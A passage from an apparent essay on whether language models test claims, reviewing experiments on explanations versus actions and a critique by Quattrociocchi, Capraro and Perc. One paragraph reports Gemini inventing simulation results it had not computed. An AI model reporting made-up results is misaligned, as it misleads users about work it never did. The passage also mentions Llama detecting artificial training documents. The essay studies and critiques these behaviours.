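The difference between the two tasks is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. The interval excludes zero, so there probably is a difference, but it could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the one observed. The tasks also differ in the number of available actions, in difficulty and in how much good advice the model is likely to have read about them, so we can't attribute the difference to how much the model could observe. Chacón Sartori acknowledges this and claims only to show that the pattern is possible. In a separate test of how much history to give the model, the average rate of successful actions was 33% with five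 past rounds and 20% with ten, both far below the 72% in the main result. He takes the decline as a sign that the model doesn't build on accumulated evidence, but the results varied widely from program to program.

His experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that an action will work, and that the action's success does little to show the explanation is right. So we can't find out which reasons a model acts on by checking how sensible its explanations are.

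### Is there anywhere for a claim to be tested?

Some critics would say that all these experiments look for something language models cannot have. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the models have "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". In their view, a model generates each word from learned probabilities and distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, not true claims from false ones. They also hold that models cannot monitor their own uncertainty, and that adding cameras changes little, because the model receives processed images and doesn't explore the world with a body.

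The argument from likely words risks the redescription fallacy, since a system might test claims *in order to* produce a likely continuation. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and the flight experiment counts against the strongest version of the view. In it, the model had an internal state that tracked the user's preferences, changed with the evidence and affected the recommendation. The model's uncertainty also rose and fell with that of the Bayesian program, at least to some extent. If "locus" means a single place, the critics may be right, since the relevant information was spread over many layers and positions. But a system can test a claim without doing so in one place, as the brain presumably does.

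Models that reason in writing can also test claims in the text they write, rather than only in their weights. In the protein task, they often spent thousands of words rechecking a correct answer, and their mistakes were mostly arithmetic slips. The same models reach nearly exact answers when they write out their reasoning and fail without it, so the text does some of what checking would do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the text only imitates checking, but that is hard to defend given this difference in performance.

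Gemini's invented simulations fit the critics' account better. The model correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but nothing stopped it from reporting results it didn't have. When it could run code, the numbers came from an actual calculation and the problem largely disappeared. The check then depended partly on a tool whose output the model couldn't simply make up. People also rely on outside checks, such as the engineer's log.

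A narrower version of the criticism is therefore plausible, namely that present models can test claims but nothing ensures that they do so when it matters. Llama could detect that its training documents looked artificial, but the training process made no use of that ability.
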